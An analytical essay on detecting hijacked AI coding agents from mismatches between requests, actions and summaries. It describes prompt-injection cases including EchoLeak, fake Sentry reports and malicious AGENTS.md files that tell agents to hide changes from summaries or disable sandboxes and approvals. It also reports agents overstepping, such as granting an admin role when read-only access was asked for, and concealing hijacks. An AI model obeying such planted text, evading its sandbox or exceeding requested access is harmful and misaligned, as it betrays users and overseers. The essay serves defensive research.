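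In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot. A planted email could make Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its reply, and loading the image would send the data to the attacker. The user had not asked for such an image, so the reply was inconsistent with the request, but a checker that examined only tool calls would have missed this mismatch because it was in the reply. Aim Labs found the flaw through its own research, and Microsoft fixed it and reported that no customers had been affected.

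In June 2026, the security company Tenet described a way to hijack coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Anyone can send Sentry a false report using a key that websites display publicly (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Tenet's false reports contained commands formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent read the report and ran the command. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

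Agents at over 100 real organisations acted on the false reports, but TechSpective (2026) describes the attack as a controlled test, so it doesn't show that criminals have used the method. There was little basis for inconsistency between an agent's modules, because the developer had left the choice of action open and running a recommended fix is a reasonable part of fixing errors. The attack came to light because Tenet had carried it out; according to Muncaster, conventional security tools detected nothing malicious.

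A demonstration by NVIDIA creates a mismatch that would be easier to check. A malicious software library detects that Codex is running and writes a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions about a project. The file contains instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of summaries. If Codex follows them, the delay will appear in the record of code changes but not in its summary, much as in outcome C, so comparing the two could reveal it.

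### An attack on a real machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an October 2026 case in which the company's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Although the malicious code never ran, the agent was compromised because it was already acting for the attacker.

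The alarm went off because the package was already known to be malicious. Forever Security's researchers then investigated and noticed that the instruction had oddly come from the Downloads folder instead of a code project. This mismatch helped explain the attack, but only after the alarm had revealed it. The alarm would probably not have gone off if the attacker had used a package that nobody had yet identified as malicious.

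David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the file contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings so that a new program would start whenever Codex did. That program would install the package through a part of the operating system outside Codex's control. The file also contained instructions for Codex to start a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. A checker built into the agent might therefore have had to block the settings change, because it might never have been able to examine the installation.

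Much of the account relies on claims by Forever Security, which sells monitoring software for agents. The company doesn't know how the file reached the customer's machine. Its researchers showed that a website can place such a file in the Downloads folder, but nobody has established that this happened to the customer. David couldn't independently check the company's claim that about half of its customers run coding agents in that folder.

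### Why there are so few cases

The closest example to a hijacking discovered through inconsistency comes from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the action. Anthropic also describes one incident in which the agent tried to publish an internal report and another in which it tried to shut down processes on about two thousand computing units. In all three incidents, the agent took too much initiative, but nobody had hijacked it. Comparing the requests with the actions prevented harm, but these incidents also show why an alarm alone is weak evidence of an attacker.

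The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that inconsistencies are useless for detection. An operator who doesn't compare modules can't discover a hijack that way, and the checks in these products are recent. Hijacks are also less likely to become known if they leave the modules consistent or if the agent conceals them in its final message. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attackers often got agents to conceal hijacks this way. Demonstrations don't supply the missing evidence, because researchers choose attacks they expect to work and already know when an attack has happened.

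Companies also decide which incidents and figures to publish. Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode's classifier. The figures also combine hijacks with the agent's own mistakes.

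None of these accounts gives the share of ordinary runs that attackers hijack. This base rate would be the most useful number, because it is needed to work out how many alarms are real. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use, but that measures only the opportunity for attack. Its 85% success rate applies only after someone has sent a false report. Operators could estimate the base rate by investigating the sessions that raised an alarm and a random sample of those that did not, then publishing how many hijacks they found in each group. The sample would have to be large if hijacks are rare, and investigators would need evidence from outside the agent, such as bank records, to recognise an attack that had left the agent's modules in agreement.
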